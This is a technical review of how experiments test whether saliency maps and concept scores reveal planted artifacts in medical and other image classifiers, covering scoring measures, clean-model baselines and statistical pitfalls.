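A model can rely on a mark it never saw in training, although many experiments assume that it doesn't. The researchers had removed the patches from the retrained classifier's training images, but inserting a patch still changed its diagnosis for a third of the malignant lesions, lowering its detection rate from 83.9% to 51.2%.

When Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same areas with skin instead of pasting patches there, the large drops disappeared, so the patches had not simply been hiding something important. They suggest that the patches were too unlike anything in the training images for the classifier to give reliable predictions. This is plausible because training only adjusts a network's response to the training images. A bright oval still activates features for colour, edges and round shapes, and the final layers, which were never trained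 to disregard the oval, convert those activations into a diagnosis.

An unfamiliar mark can also resemble something the model has learned. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest this is why their red circles switched the prediction from benign to malignant for about 1.5% of images. Malignant lesions often contain dots, blobs and streaks, and a small circle may look similar enough to raise the score.

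A third possibility is that traces of the patches remained in the images used to retrain the classifier. Nauta and colleagues' masks sometimes left part of a patch's edge uncovered, and the inpainting network could then restore the patch's colour. They widened the masks to prevent this, but don't report how often some colour survived. Inserted patches moved 93.4% of the predictions towards benign, as a leftover association between patches and benign lesions would. But an unfamiliar object could also push predictions consistently in one direction, so this result doesn't identify the cause.

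If a patch changes the retrained classifier's diagnosis, a saliency map that highlights the patch is correct. An experimenter who assumed that the classifier did not rely on the patch would record the highlight as a false alarm.

Rane and colleagues assume that the lens has zero true importance in the last two layers of their clean model. They make the same assumption about the timestamp in the model trained with lenses in 40% of melanomas. A model trained on images without a mark didn't learn to associate that mark with melanoma, but the mark may still change its predictions.

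Their accuracy gap can't test the assumption either. It is the difference between a model's accuracy on test images marked at the same rate as its training images and its accuracy on unmarked ones. The clean model's training rate is zero, so both accuracies come from the same unmarked test set and the gap is zero by definition.

The clean model may also react to a lens border. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues added a black frame, which looks much like a lens border, the predictions of a classifier trained on ordinary skin images changed by about 31 points. The clean model may react differently because it is a different network and its training images excluded photographs with a natural microscope lens, but there is no good reason to assume that it does.

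The direct check is to run the paired test on the clean model with the same images and mark used for the planted model. Rane and colleagues already ran their clean model on nine test sets with lenses to compute explanation scores, so comparing its predictions on those images with its predictions on the unmarked versions would require no new training.

Of the four studies, only Nauta and colleagues report this check. Huang and colleagues show their planted models images with and without the dot to locate its influence within the model, but they report only average accuracy for the model trained without dots. Mikołajczyk and colleagues have no clean model, and their red circle is a partial substitute. The 2025 study of gradual interventions included a classifier trained without patches, but it blended patches into only ten melanoma images, which are too few to estimate how often a diagnosis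 changes.

When a model trained without the artifact also reacts to it, its result can serve as a baseline. Inserted patches changed 69.5% of the original classifier's diagnoses and 33.5% of the retrained one's, so roughly 36 percentage points of the effect come from training on images with patches. This estimate is approximate because the two classifiers start from different scores, and a score closer to the decision threshold needs a smaller change to cross it.

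A control model trained with the mark at the same rate in every class might be a better baseline. Because the mark would not help predict the class during training, this model would probably rely on it less than a model that had never seen it would. A paired test could confirm this.

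## How are detections and false alarms counted?

Experimenters convert each explanation, whether a heat map, a list of concept scores or an edited photograph, into a number so they can compare it with the model's measured reliance on the artifact. They count the artifact as reported if the number reaches a threshold they choose. A report is a hit if the model relies on the artifact and a false alarm if it doesn't.

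### Attribution inside the mask

The simplest score for a saliency map is the share of its total that falls on the mark:

share inside the mask = attribution summed over the mark's pixels / attribution summed over all pixels.

Many maps contain negative values, so the experimenter must take absolute values or drop the negative part, and papers should state which. Pfau and colleagues instead use the mean attribution per ink pixel, which doesn't automatically grow with the amount of ink. Their preferred maps satisfy completeness, meaning that the values in an image add up to the model's confidence in its prediction. The attribution on the ink is then a portion of that confidence, so it makes sense to average it over many images.

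Completeness doesn't make two models' saliency values comparable, though. Pfau and colleagues compared a model trained with ink in 66% of the photographs in every class with one trained only on inked photographs. They could not distinguish the models' confidence distributions, but the saliency distributions differed clearly. They concluded that each model's saliency needs its own normalisation.

Ranking the pixels avoids the problem of scale. Let P be the top-ranked pixels, for example the highest 10%, and A the pixels of the artifact. Pfau and colleagues compute the share of P inside A. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compute the share of A inside P, which they call confounder sensitivity. The two scores have the same numerator but differ greatly for small artifacts. Huang and colleagues' large green dot covers about 0.6% of the image. If every pixel of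 the dot is in a map's top 10%, the map scores 0.06 on the first measure and 1 on the second. A random map scores 0.006 and 0.10. Both scores are hard to interpret without the size of the artifact and the cut-off.

Sun and colleagues added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a blocked-out edge to between 0% and 100% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. They scored only images whose prediction flipped when the mark was added or removed, which is a sensible way to select cases for counting hits. But they also expected a good method to score 0 when no images had a planted mark. If they used the same selection there, the two requirements conflict, because even a model trained without planted marks depends on the mark when adding or removing it flips the prediction. False alarms need to be counted on images whose predictions hardly change when the mark is added or removed.

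Their second score is the correlation between the map of an image with the mark and the map of the same image without it. It should be high for a clean model and fall as a model relies more on the mark. It doesn't measure where the map changed, so it needs to be used with a score that uses the mask.

### Subtracting what the clean model shows

All of these scores can be high because the mark is conspicuous. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) addresses this by scoring differences in attribution. Its model contrast score gives two models the same images and compares their average attribution in a region. Of the two companion scores, one compares different inputs to the same model, and the other compares inputs that the model treats almost identically. The paper restricts all three scores to false positive explanations, so they don't provide a hit rate.

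In an invented example, a mark covers 4% of the image but holds 20% of the attribution in the planted model's map and 15% in the clean model's. An evenly spread map would put 4% of the attribution on the mark, so the planted model's map exceeds that share by 16 percentage points. The clean model's map also exceeds it by 11 points, so only the remaining 5 points can count as evidence that the planted model relies on the mark.

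The subtraction is fair only if a paired test has shown that the clean model ignores the mark. Even then, the 5 points may be no larger than the usual difference between two training runs, and comparing a single pair of models can't rule that out.

### Adebayo's three measures

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compare whole maps instead of adding up pixels inside a mask. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Their three measures, and a variant of the third, differ in the model and input used to produce the maps. The "ideal map" in the table highlights only the planted mark.

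| Measure | First map | Compared with | Meaning of high similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Planted model, marked image | Ideal map | The method finds a mark that the user already suspects |
| Cause for concern | Planted model, unmarked image | Clean model, unmarked image | A user who sees only unmarked images gets no warning |
| False alarm | Clean model, marked image | Planted model, marked image | The two models look alike, although only one has the shortcut |
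| False alarm against the ideal map | Clean model, marked image | Ideal map | The method highlights a mark that the model doesn't use |

Similarity between saliency maps is measured with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues count scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two unrelated natural photographs score below 0.005.

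Despite its name, a high "cause for concern" score is bad, because it means the planted model's map gives the user no cause for concern. The score also measures usefulness more than accuracy. A map of an unmarked image can't highlight a mark that isn't there, so even a perfectly accurate method might score high.

The known-signal measure has a different weakness, because its ideal map is correct only if the planted model uses the mark alone. If the model uses both the mark and the lesion, an accurate map highlights both and scores lower as a result. Two maps can also be similar for reasons unrelated to the mark. If the maps of both models highlighted the lesion and not the mark, the ordinary false-alarm measure would be high even though there was no false alarm. The variant that uses the ideal map avoids this problem, so it is the better measure of false alarms. The gradient-based maps that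 Adebayo and colleagues tested scored at least 0.41 on this variant for the tag.

### Scores for named concepts

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", is the standard score for a concept vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, compute it in three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that separates a layer's activations for images with the concept, such as "ruler", from those for random images, and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the concept vector v.
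2. For each melanoma image x, compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the melanoma score that the rest of the network computes from them. S(x) is the rate at which the melanoma score rises as the activations move towards "ruler".
3. Divide the number of melanoma images with S(x) above zero by the number of melanoma images.

A concept with no consistent effect raises the melanoma score in about half the images and lowers it in the rest, so the neutral TCAV value is 0.5. TCAV uses only the sign of S(x), so if moving towards "ruler" raises every melanoma score by a negligible amount, TCAV is 1, the same as for a model that depends heavily on rulers.

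Rane and colleagues rescale the TCAV score to |TCAV − 0.5| / 0.5, so that a neutral score of 0.5 becomes 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both become 0.8, so the rescaled score no longer shows whether the concept counts for or against melanoma. In a planting experiment, the experimenter knows the expected direction and could require the original score to be on the expected side of 0.5.

A vector fitted to a random collection of images also gets a TCAV score, and that score needn't be 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the concept's vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They halve the significance threshold to allow for two hypotheses. The test removes concepts whose scores depend on the choice of random images, but with 500 runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. If the scores have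 a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.515 is easily significant. Scoring random collections as if they were concepts would give a more demanding comparison, because the score for "ruler" would have to differ from their scores as well as from 0.5.

For linear probes, Rane and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true labels beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

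Plain accuracy would not show whether a probe can detect lenses. In the test set with lenses in 10% of melanomas, fewer than 2% of all images have a lens, so a probe that always predicts "no lens" is more than 98% accurate but has a kappa of 0. A high kappa shows that the layer contains information about the lens, but not that the model uses it.

Their own method, ICON, scores a concept by the share of the variation in a layer's activations that it explains. Where concepts overlap with one another or with the diagnosis, the stronger variable gets the shared part. To compare ICON with probes and TCAV, Rane and colleagues divide each score by the sum of the scores for all the variables:

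normalised importance = score of the concept / sum of the scores of all concepts and diagnoses.

Rane and colleagues have nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, so equal shares would be about 5.6% each. The normalised figure for one concept also depends on the other 17. Suppose the lens has a raw score of 0.3 in two models, while the other scores add up to 2.7 in the first and 1.2 in the second. Its normalised importance doubles from 10% to 20% although its raw score hasn't changed. The paper also reports raw scores, and a reader should check that both support the same conclusion.

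Planting the artifact at several rates also tests whether a method's score rises with the model's reliance on it. A method can pass this test and still raise false alarms. If its score for the lens rises steadily from 10% in the clean model to 40% in the most reliant one, it ranks the models correctly, but a user who has only the clean model sees an importance of 10% for something the model ignores. A good score must also be near zero in the clean model.

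Huang and colleagues use a different kind of score. Their method divides the evidence for each diagnosis among a few axes, each with two opposite ends, and they compute what share of the evidence that the green dot adds for melanoma falls on a single end. They then remove that axis, test whether accuracy on the reversed images recovers, and compare the result with removing other axes. The removal test is useful because it checks the explanation against the model's predictions. The share alone can't measure false alarms, because the dot might add almost no evidence in a clean model and most of it could still fall on one end.

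### Scoring an edited image

A counterfactual explanation needs two checks. The first is whether the edit adds or removes the mark. If a model has learned to associate a green dot with melanoma, an edit that turns a mole into a melanoma should add a dot, and one that turns a dotted melanoma into a mole should remove it. A person or a separately trained detector can judge this. Huang and colleagues similarly used an independently trained network to judge whether edited blood cells looked as mature as intended.

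The second check is whether the change to the mark is enough by itself to change the prediction. Generators usually alter several things at once, so when a dot appears, the prediction may change because the lesion also became darker. To test the mark alone, the experimenter can copy only the edited pixels around it into the original photograph and run the classifier again.

| Does the edit change the mark? | Does that change alone flip the prediction? | Reading |
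|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct report of the mark's influence on this image |
| Yes | No | The mark may contribute, but the edit doesn't show that it decides the prediction |
| No | Not applicable | No report, which is a miss if the paired test shows reliance |

Huang and colleagues re-classify the whole edited image until the prediction flips. This shows that the edit as a whole works but can't distinguish the first two rows. A generator trained on images in which dots accompany melanoma may also draw a dot whenever it draws a melanoma, whichever classifier it is supposed to explain. Running the same generator with the clean model would show whether it does.

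### From scores to flags

To count errors, the experimenter needs a yes or no for each model. A model is flagged if its score passes a threshold, and then

hit rate = flagged models that rely on the mark / all models that rely on it,

false-alarm rate = flagged models that don't rely on the mark / all models that don't.

Models should be grouped by their measured reliance on the mark. Adebayo and colleagues start with unmarked images that the model does not already assign to the marked class. They add the mark and compute the share of images that switch to that class. They count a model as relying on the mark if the share is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every class and every mark they tested.

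These limits exclude many models. On malignant lesions, Nauta and colleagues' original patch classifier would score about 0.78 and their retrained one about 0.39, so the original wouldn't count as relying on patches and the retrained one wouldn't count as normal. Excluding such models makes errors easier to define, but the resulting rates apply only to extreme cases.

The threshold for flagging must also be numerical. Rane and colleagues call a concept a false positive if a method gives it "appreciable importance" even though the model's representation doesn't depend on it. They don't define "appreciable" numerically, so a reader could count a score of 8% for a clean model as a false positive or not.

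Experimenters must fix the threshold before they see the scores, because choosing it afterwards can make a useless method look good. Suppose the scores for ten planted and ten clean models are pure noise. With a threshold fixed in advance, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are equal on average. If the experimenter instead picks the threshold that best separates the two groups, the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 23 percentage points on average, and by at least 40 points in about one experiment in five. To avoid this, experimenters can set the threshold on one batch of clean models and test it on new models. They can also report the AUC across models, which needs no threshold. Here the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reliant model scores above a randomly chosen non-reliant one.

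The chance of at least one false alarm on a model rises with the number of artifacts tested. If a method has a 5% false-alarm rate for each artifact and a user checks nine, that chance is 37%, assuming the errors are independent. A paper should therefore state whether its false-alarm rate is per artifact or per model.

### Why the unit is the trained model

An explanation method can produce thousands of maps from a single model, but they all describe the same set of weights. If 800 of 1,000 maps from one planted model highlight the mark, the 95% interval for that share is narrow, about 77% to 82%, but it applies only to that model's maps. Someone auditing a different model needs to know how often the method is right across models, and the experiment tested only one. Another training run on the same images could rely on the mark more or less, or encode it in a way that the method misses.

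Rane and colleagues have only one clean skin model, and running it on more auditing datasets doesn't increase that number. Zero false alarms in one model gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0% to 97.5% for the false alarm rate. In their experiment on simulated images, they trained 90 models with different architectures, starting points and causes of the outcome.

Huang and colleagues use three training runs per dataset, and zero false alarms in three models would still be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 71%. An experimenter would need 36 clean models with no false alarms to bring that upper limit below 10%. Their usual procedure also learns the axes of all three runs together and encourages them to match, so agreement among the runs isn't independent confirmation.

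Ten models of each kind can establish little, as a second invented example shows. A method flags 8 of 10 planted models, all of which rely on the mark, and 3 of 10 clean models, none of which do. The hit rate is 80%, with an exact 95% interval of about 44% to 97%, and the false-alarm rate is 30%, with an interval of about 7% to 65%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07 for the difference. The method looks useful, but these results don't quite rule out that it flags both kinds of model equally often.

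### What a flag means outside the experiment

Even if those two rates were exact, they wouldn't give the chance that a flagged model relies on the artifact. That also depends on the base rate, the share of models that rely on it before anyone runs the method:

chance that a flag is right = (hit rate × base rate) / [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)].

Suppose 20 of 100 models rely on the artifact. The method flags 16 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80, so 16 of its 40 flags, or 40%, are right. In the experiment, 8 of 11 flags, or 73%, were right. The share was higher because the experimenter had made half of the models rely on the artifact.

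With the hit rate held at 0.8, a flag would be right about 75% of the time if the false-alarm rate were at the lower end of its interval, but only about 23% of the time if it were at the upper end. Nobody knows the base rate for skin lesion classifiers in use, so a developer should treat a flag as a reason to run a paired test. In this example, 4 of the 60 unflagged models rely on the artifact, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance that a model relies on it from 20% to about 7%.

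## Do saliency maps show the planted artifact, and only when the model uses it?

Saliency maps often highlight a compact planted mark, such as a text tag, when the model relies on it. Several common methods also highlight the mark when the model ignores it, and they do badly with artifacts that spread over the whole image. Most of this evidence comes from X-rays and photographs of animals. On skin, Pfau and colleagues tested real ink in ordinary clinical photographs, and their main result was weak.

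### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest map is the gradient. For a class score F and a pixel value x, the pixel's saliency is

|∂F/∂x|,

the rate at which the class score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. One backward pass through the network, from the class score to the image, gives this number for every pixel.

Taking the absolute value is one reason a saliency map can highlight a ruler that the model doesn't use. Suppose brightening one pixel of a ruler's tick raises the melanoma score by 0.02 and brightening the next pixel lowers it by 0.02. A tick that darkens both pixels equally leaves the score unchanged, but both pixels appear on the map with a saliency of 0.02. This is likely at sharp edges because the early layers of image classifiers contain many edge detectors. Plotting software also tends to stretch each map to the full range of colours, so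 a negligible influence can look as strong as a decisive one.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image (Adebayo and colleagues used 50). Averaging removes speckle, but the ruler's edges are in every copy, so they can remain in the averaged map.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, usually a black one, and brightens it gradually until it becomes the photograph:

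attribution = (x − baseline value) × average gradient along the way.

With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero even if the prediction depends on it. The map would therefore leave out a black lens border or a ruler's black ticks, while the ruler's white body would get the largest possible multiplier. Tests of dark artifacts on skin should repeat the calculation with a different baseline.

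Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. At each unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, it passes a gradient back only if the unit was active and the gradient is positive. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) found that methods which alter the backward pass and accumulate only positive contributions don't respond to changes in a network's higher layers. Those layers turn features into a diagnosis, so a map that doesn't depend on them can outline the ruler but can't show how the ruler affects the diagnosis.

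Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer, each of which records where in the image one learned feature occurs. It has three steps:

1. For each feature map, average the gradient of the class score over all positions. The result is the feature's weight.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together and set negative values to zero.
3. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

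Grad-CAM gives a feature the same weight everywhere in the image. In a network such as VGG-16, which has several layers after the feature maps, a feature can matter over the lesion but not at the edge of the image. If a feature for dark streaks counts towards melanoma and a ruler's ticks also activate it, the map highlights the ruler even if the ticks don't affect the melanoma score. In DenseNet-121, only one averaging step and one linear layer follow the feature maps, so Grad-CAM's weighted sum of features is close to each position's real contribution to the class score. The map can still highlight a ruler that doesn't affect the prediction, because it covers one class at a time. If the ruler raises every class score by the same amount, the predicted probabilities don't change.

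Grad-CAM is also coarse. For an image 224 pixels wide, DenseNet-121's final grid is 7 by 7 cells, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. The larger green dot that Huang and colleagues planted is only 20 pixels wide, so its highlight would spill onto the surrounding skin.

Perturbation methods edit the image and measure how the score changes, much as a paired test does. Occlusion covers one square at a time and records how far the score falls. LIME divides the image into regions, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The model's coefficients become the map. SHAP approximates each region's Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when that region is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the regions.

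Occlusion and Shapley values can give different attributions when the shortcut and the lesion carry the same information. Suppose the melanoma score is 1 if either the lesion or the ruler is visible and 0 if neither is. Hiding only one of them leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both an attribution of 0. The Shapley value averages each region's contribution over the two orders in which they can be revealed. The first region revealed raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

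All three perturbation methods can wrongly indicate that the model uses a ruler, because they replace it with something else. A grey block may lower the melanoma score because the training images contained none. Even realistic filling can change a prediction, as it did when Nauta and colleagues inpainted random areas. The hidden region may also include part of the lesion, in which case the lesion's effect on the score is attributed to the ruler too.

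### Ink in clinical photographs

Pfau and colleagues applied two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and competitive gradient-times-input, to their ink models. The second multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value and keeps the result for a class only where it outranks the other classes' results for that pixel. They averaged the saliency on ink over the validation photographs of each diagnosis and standardised it separately for each dataset.

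A model that has learned to associate ink with particular diagnoses should have different ink saliency in different classes. Those differences should shrink if ink is equally common in every class during training. The variance between classes was 0.007 for the model trained on the original photographs and 0.003 for the one trained with ink in 66% of every class. This drop could easily be chance, because Levene's test, which compares the spread of two groups, gave a p-value of 0.33.

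The experiment had little statistical power because there are only seven diagnostic classes. With seven averages per model, a standard F-test would find a significant difference only if one variance were nearly six times the other, and the observed ratio is 2.3. The result is therefore compatible with either a real reduction or no reduction. Pfau and colleagues add that some bias might remain in the rebalanced model without showing up in the maps.

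In the model trained on the original photographs, ink saliency was highest for melanoma, and possibly for moles and seborrheic keratoses. These three classes had the lowest ink rates, at 58%, 48% and 58%, compared with about 66% over the whole dataset. If the model had learned only how often ink accompanies each diagnosis, ink should have counted slightly against all three. Pfau and colleagues conclude that it counted in favour of melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. They suggest that ink resembles pigment, which would explain this better than the ink rates do, but the maps can't confirm it.

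In their second test, they checked whether saliency on ink predicts the model's errors. They sorted the validation photographs by ink saliency, measured accuracy on the lowest tenth, and then measured it again as they added photographs with higher saliency. For most diagnoses, accuracy fell as they added photographs (Kendall's τ = −0.889, where −1 means it fell at every step). For melanoma and seborrheic keratosis it rose (τ = 0.806), as it would if the model treated ink as a sign of those two diseases. Both p-values are below 0.0001, but they probably overstate the evidence, because each group of photographs contains all the earlier ones and the accuracy measurements therefore aren't independent.

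The methods gave different results when Pfau and colleagues combined all the diagnoses. Competitive gradient-times-input predicted errors best when scored by the share of its most salient pixels that fell on ink, but did not predict them when scored by its average saliency on ink. One of the two Grad-CAM scores also did not predict errors. The opposite trends for different diagnoses may have cancelled out in these curves, which come from a single split of the data. Even so, a user who picked one method and one score would have had an even chance of concluding that saliency on ink does not predict errors.

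Evidence that doesn't depend on the maps suggests that rebalancing did change the model. When everything except the ink was blanked out, the original model kept its prediction for 52% of images. The rebalanced model switched to the catch-all class "Other" for 79%, which is sensible when no lesion is visible. The original model's mean AUC was lower on photographs with ink (0.744) than on those without (0.773), while the rebalanced model's was nearly the same on both (0.746 and 0.744). The photographs with and without ink show different patients, so the AUC gap is only suggestive.

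Pfau and colleagues didn't set a threshold above which a model counts as flagged, so their experiment gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate.

### Tags in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo and colleagues ran a more direct test outside dermatology, using hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a tag with a hospital's initials onto images of one age group. They trained five models for each condition. They also measured how much the clean models relied on the tag and found that it was little. If a clean model's map highlights the tag, it can therefore be called a false alarm with much more confidence than in experiments that only assume the clean model ignores the tag.

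The table compares each method's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The first number in each cell is the similarity for planted models, and the second is for clean models shown the same tag. A good method would have a high first number and a low second one.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
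| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The clean models score nearly as high as the planted models, so the planted models' scores alone make the methods, especially Guided Backpropagation, look like better detectors than they are. The largest gap is 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands, and most are below 0.10. For gradient maps of dogs, the clean models' maps match the ideal map better than the planted models' maps do.

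These are similarity scores, so a false-alarm similarity of 0.56 doesn't mean that 56% of clean models would be flagged. The scores may be high because structural similarity compares two maps window by window, and windows that are blank in both maps match perfectly. Since an ideal map of a small tag is blank almost everywhere, an almost empty map could score well without highlighting the tag. A completely blank map would have been a better reference point than the paper's pair of unrelated photographs.

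A user who doesn't suspect the tag might only look at maps of images without it. On unmarked hand X-rays, the planted and clean models' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. On the paper's scale, the lower values mean the maps look only weakly alike, so a user could notice a difference, but it wouldn't reveal a tag. Two clean models trained from different starting points may also have different maps. The paper gives no similarity for such pairs, although the researchers could have computed it with their five models per condition.

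Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for those who saw SmoothGrad maps and those who saw only the predictions.

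| Shown to participants | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Planted model, no warning | Planted model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The maps lowered people's median trust in the planted models from 4 to 3, which is a neutral rating, not a rejection. More surprisingly, warning participants about possible spurious signals made no difference to the median, though it should have put them in the best position to use the maps. Among warned participants, only those who saw concept scores rejected the planted model, with a median of 2.

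An earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues, from 2020, found better results for saliency maps. They trained a classifier on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, and it labelled 97% of empty backgrounds with the matching animal. They then compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map of the background, weighted by the saliency the background gets when no animal is present. Similarities ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. These scores measure how well the maps match a background the model is known to use, not how often maps highlight an artifact the model ignores.

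In that study's 54-person user test, the planted model got median ratings of 2 with Gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, while a normal model got 4, 4 and 3. Most participants said the planted model's maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, and mostly cited its predictions as the reason.

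### Three marks in chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues added methods that the 2022 study left out. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, adding a mark to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. They compared Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method called Gifsplanation, using up to 100 test images for each evaluation.

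SHAP did best of the five methods, but it was much better at finding a hospital tag in the corner than thin bright lines running down the image. Sun and colleagues attribute this to SHAP scoring the image by region, since a small tag fits inside one region but a long line crosses many. A ruler is shaped more like the line than the tag, so SHAP may not find rulers as well as it finds tags.

Guided Backpropagation scored similarly whether or not the training images contained the mark. This fits the findings on higher layers and is the study's clearest sign that a method responds to the mark's appearance. The gradient-based methods performed poorly overall.

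Sun and colleagues also tested Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation. A generator first produces a map for each disease, showing what would have to change in the X-ray, and a logistic regression then makes the diagnosis using only those maps. Attri-Net had the best balance of scores across the three marks, and in the example with bright lines it was the only method whose highlights a person could interpret.

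Attri-Net can't be used to audit an existing classifier, though, because its maps explain only its own predictions. A hospital that already has a ResNet would have to replace it with Attri-Net to get these maps. The comparison with SHAP is also loose because the two methods explained different models. In the examples, SHAP tended to highlight only the planted mark, while Attri-Net also highlighted the heart, which may reflect a real difference in how the two models reach a diagnosis.

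Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. That seems fair for hits on compact marks. The conclusion is less secure for false alarms, because the study scored only images whose prediction changed when the mark changed. Some results are also missing for the models trained with the mark on every positive image, because no test image met this condition. This is odd, since those models should have relied on the mark most, and Sun and colleagues don't explain it. They present the scores only in graphs and don't report the proportion of models flagged.

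### Watermarks, and maps trained to look right

Two newer studies address different weaknesses of these tests, and neither uses skin images. Hinns and Martens (2025) argue in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a single average, such as Pfau and colleagues' saliency on ink, means little without something to compare it with. Their method divides each image into named parts and ranks them by average saliency, which shows whether a watermark outranks the eyes or the mane.

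The test used ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images. A separate network was trained for each watermark rate, and maps for every network were computed on the same fully watermarked test set. The watermark stood out in the maps once 15% of the training zebras had one, while accuracy stayed fairly stable until the rate passed 25%. Because the test images were the same for every network, the watermark's visibility alone can't explain why its rank rose with the training rate. This is good evidence that the maps responded to what the networks had learned, possibly before the effect showed in their accuracy.

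The watermark's rank was much less informative at rates above 25%. It moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5 out of 12 parts, while the accuracy gap between watermarked and clean images grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. A watermark could therefore rank near the top whether the model relied on it slightly or totally. Hinns and Martens also had to name "watermark" as one of the parts in advance. In their first experiment, they widened their masks by two pixels because saliency tended to peak at the edges of parts. The same tendency makes results for rulers suspect.

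Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied saliency maps that a developer has deliberately improved through explanation-guided learning. This method penalises a model during training if its saliency falls outside an area that a person has marked as relevant, which for a skin classifier would be the lesion. The researchers placed clothing items from the Fashion-MNIST dataset on photographic backgrounds from CIFAR-10 and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the item's class, or a colour cast over the whole image.

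Penalising the maps raised the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts improved by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although it improved the maps less. In one case with a strong corner square, a combination of methods made the model rely more on the clothing, but the maps shifted towards the clothing more than the model's behaviour did.

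This weakens the value of a map that doesn't highlight the artifact. If developers have trained a skin classifier to keep its saliency on the lesion, a map that doesn't highlight a ruler shows that the training met its target, but the classifier may still use the ruler. Such a model needs a paired test. Dembinsky and colleagues scored the maps by their overlap with the clothing, not with the square used as the shortcut, so their results don't show how often the maps highlighted the square.

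### Artifacts that fill the image

A colour cast has no outline for a map to highlight. It changes the lesion's own pixels along with the skin around it, so a model that relies entirely on the cast could have a map centred on the lesion, which a dermatologist would probably find reassuring. Scores based on a mask also fail, because the mask of a colour cast is the whole image and every map, including a random one, has 100% of its saliency inside it.

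Adebayo and colleagues tested a less extreme case by blurring the background of one class. Across all methods and datasets, the planted models' maps had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. They conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal reliance on blur, even for a user who suspects it. However, an appendix table with undefined labels lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on hand X-rays. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of numbers, so the size of the difference between tag and blur is uncertain.

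A large artifact is less of a problem if it is visible and separate from the object. The sky and bamboo backgrounds in the 2020 study filled most of the image, and the maps still matched them well. A blur differs because it mostly removes detail, which leaves fewer edges in the blurred area for a gradient map to pick out, even if the model uses the missing edges as its cue.

Dembinsky and colleagues also found colour casts harder to correct. Showing the model only the clothing removed the corner square and most of the background cue, but the clothing kept its tint. They could still measure the model's reliance on the shortcut by testing it on images that contained nothing else. The same approach would work for dermoscopy, where the colour balance of a camera or light source could act as a cast. An experimenter can change the tint of the whole image and check whether the prediction changes,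 without using a saliency map.

A lens border falls between these extremes. It has a clear outline but covers a lot of the image. When a circular view just fits inside a square frame, the border takes up about 21% of the area. An evenly spread map would put that share of its saliency on the border, compared with 0.6% on Huang and colleagues' larger dot. If a hit required only a fifth of the saliency to fall on the artifact, even an evenly spread map would count as a hit for the lens border, so the threshold has to depend on the artifact's size.

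### The highlighted ruler in dermoscopic images

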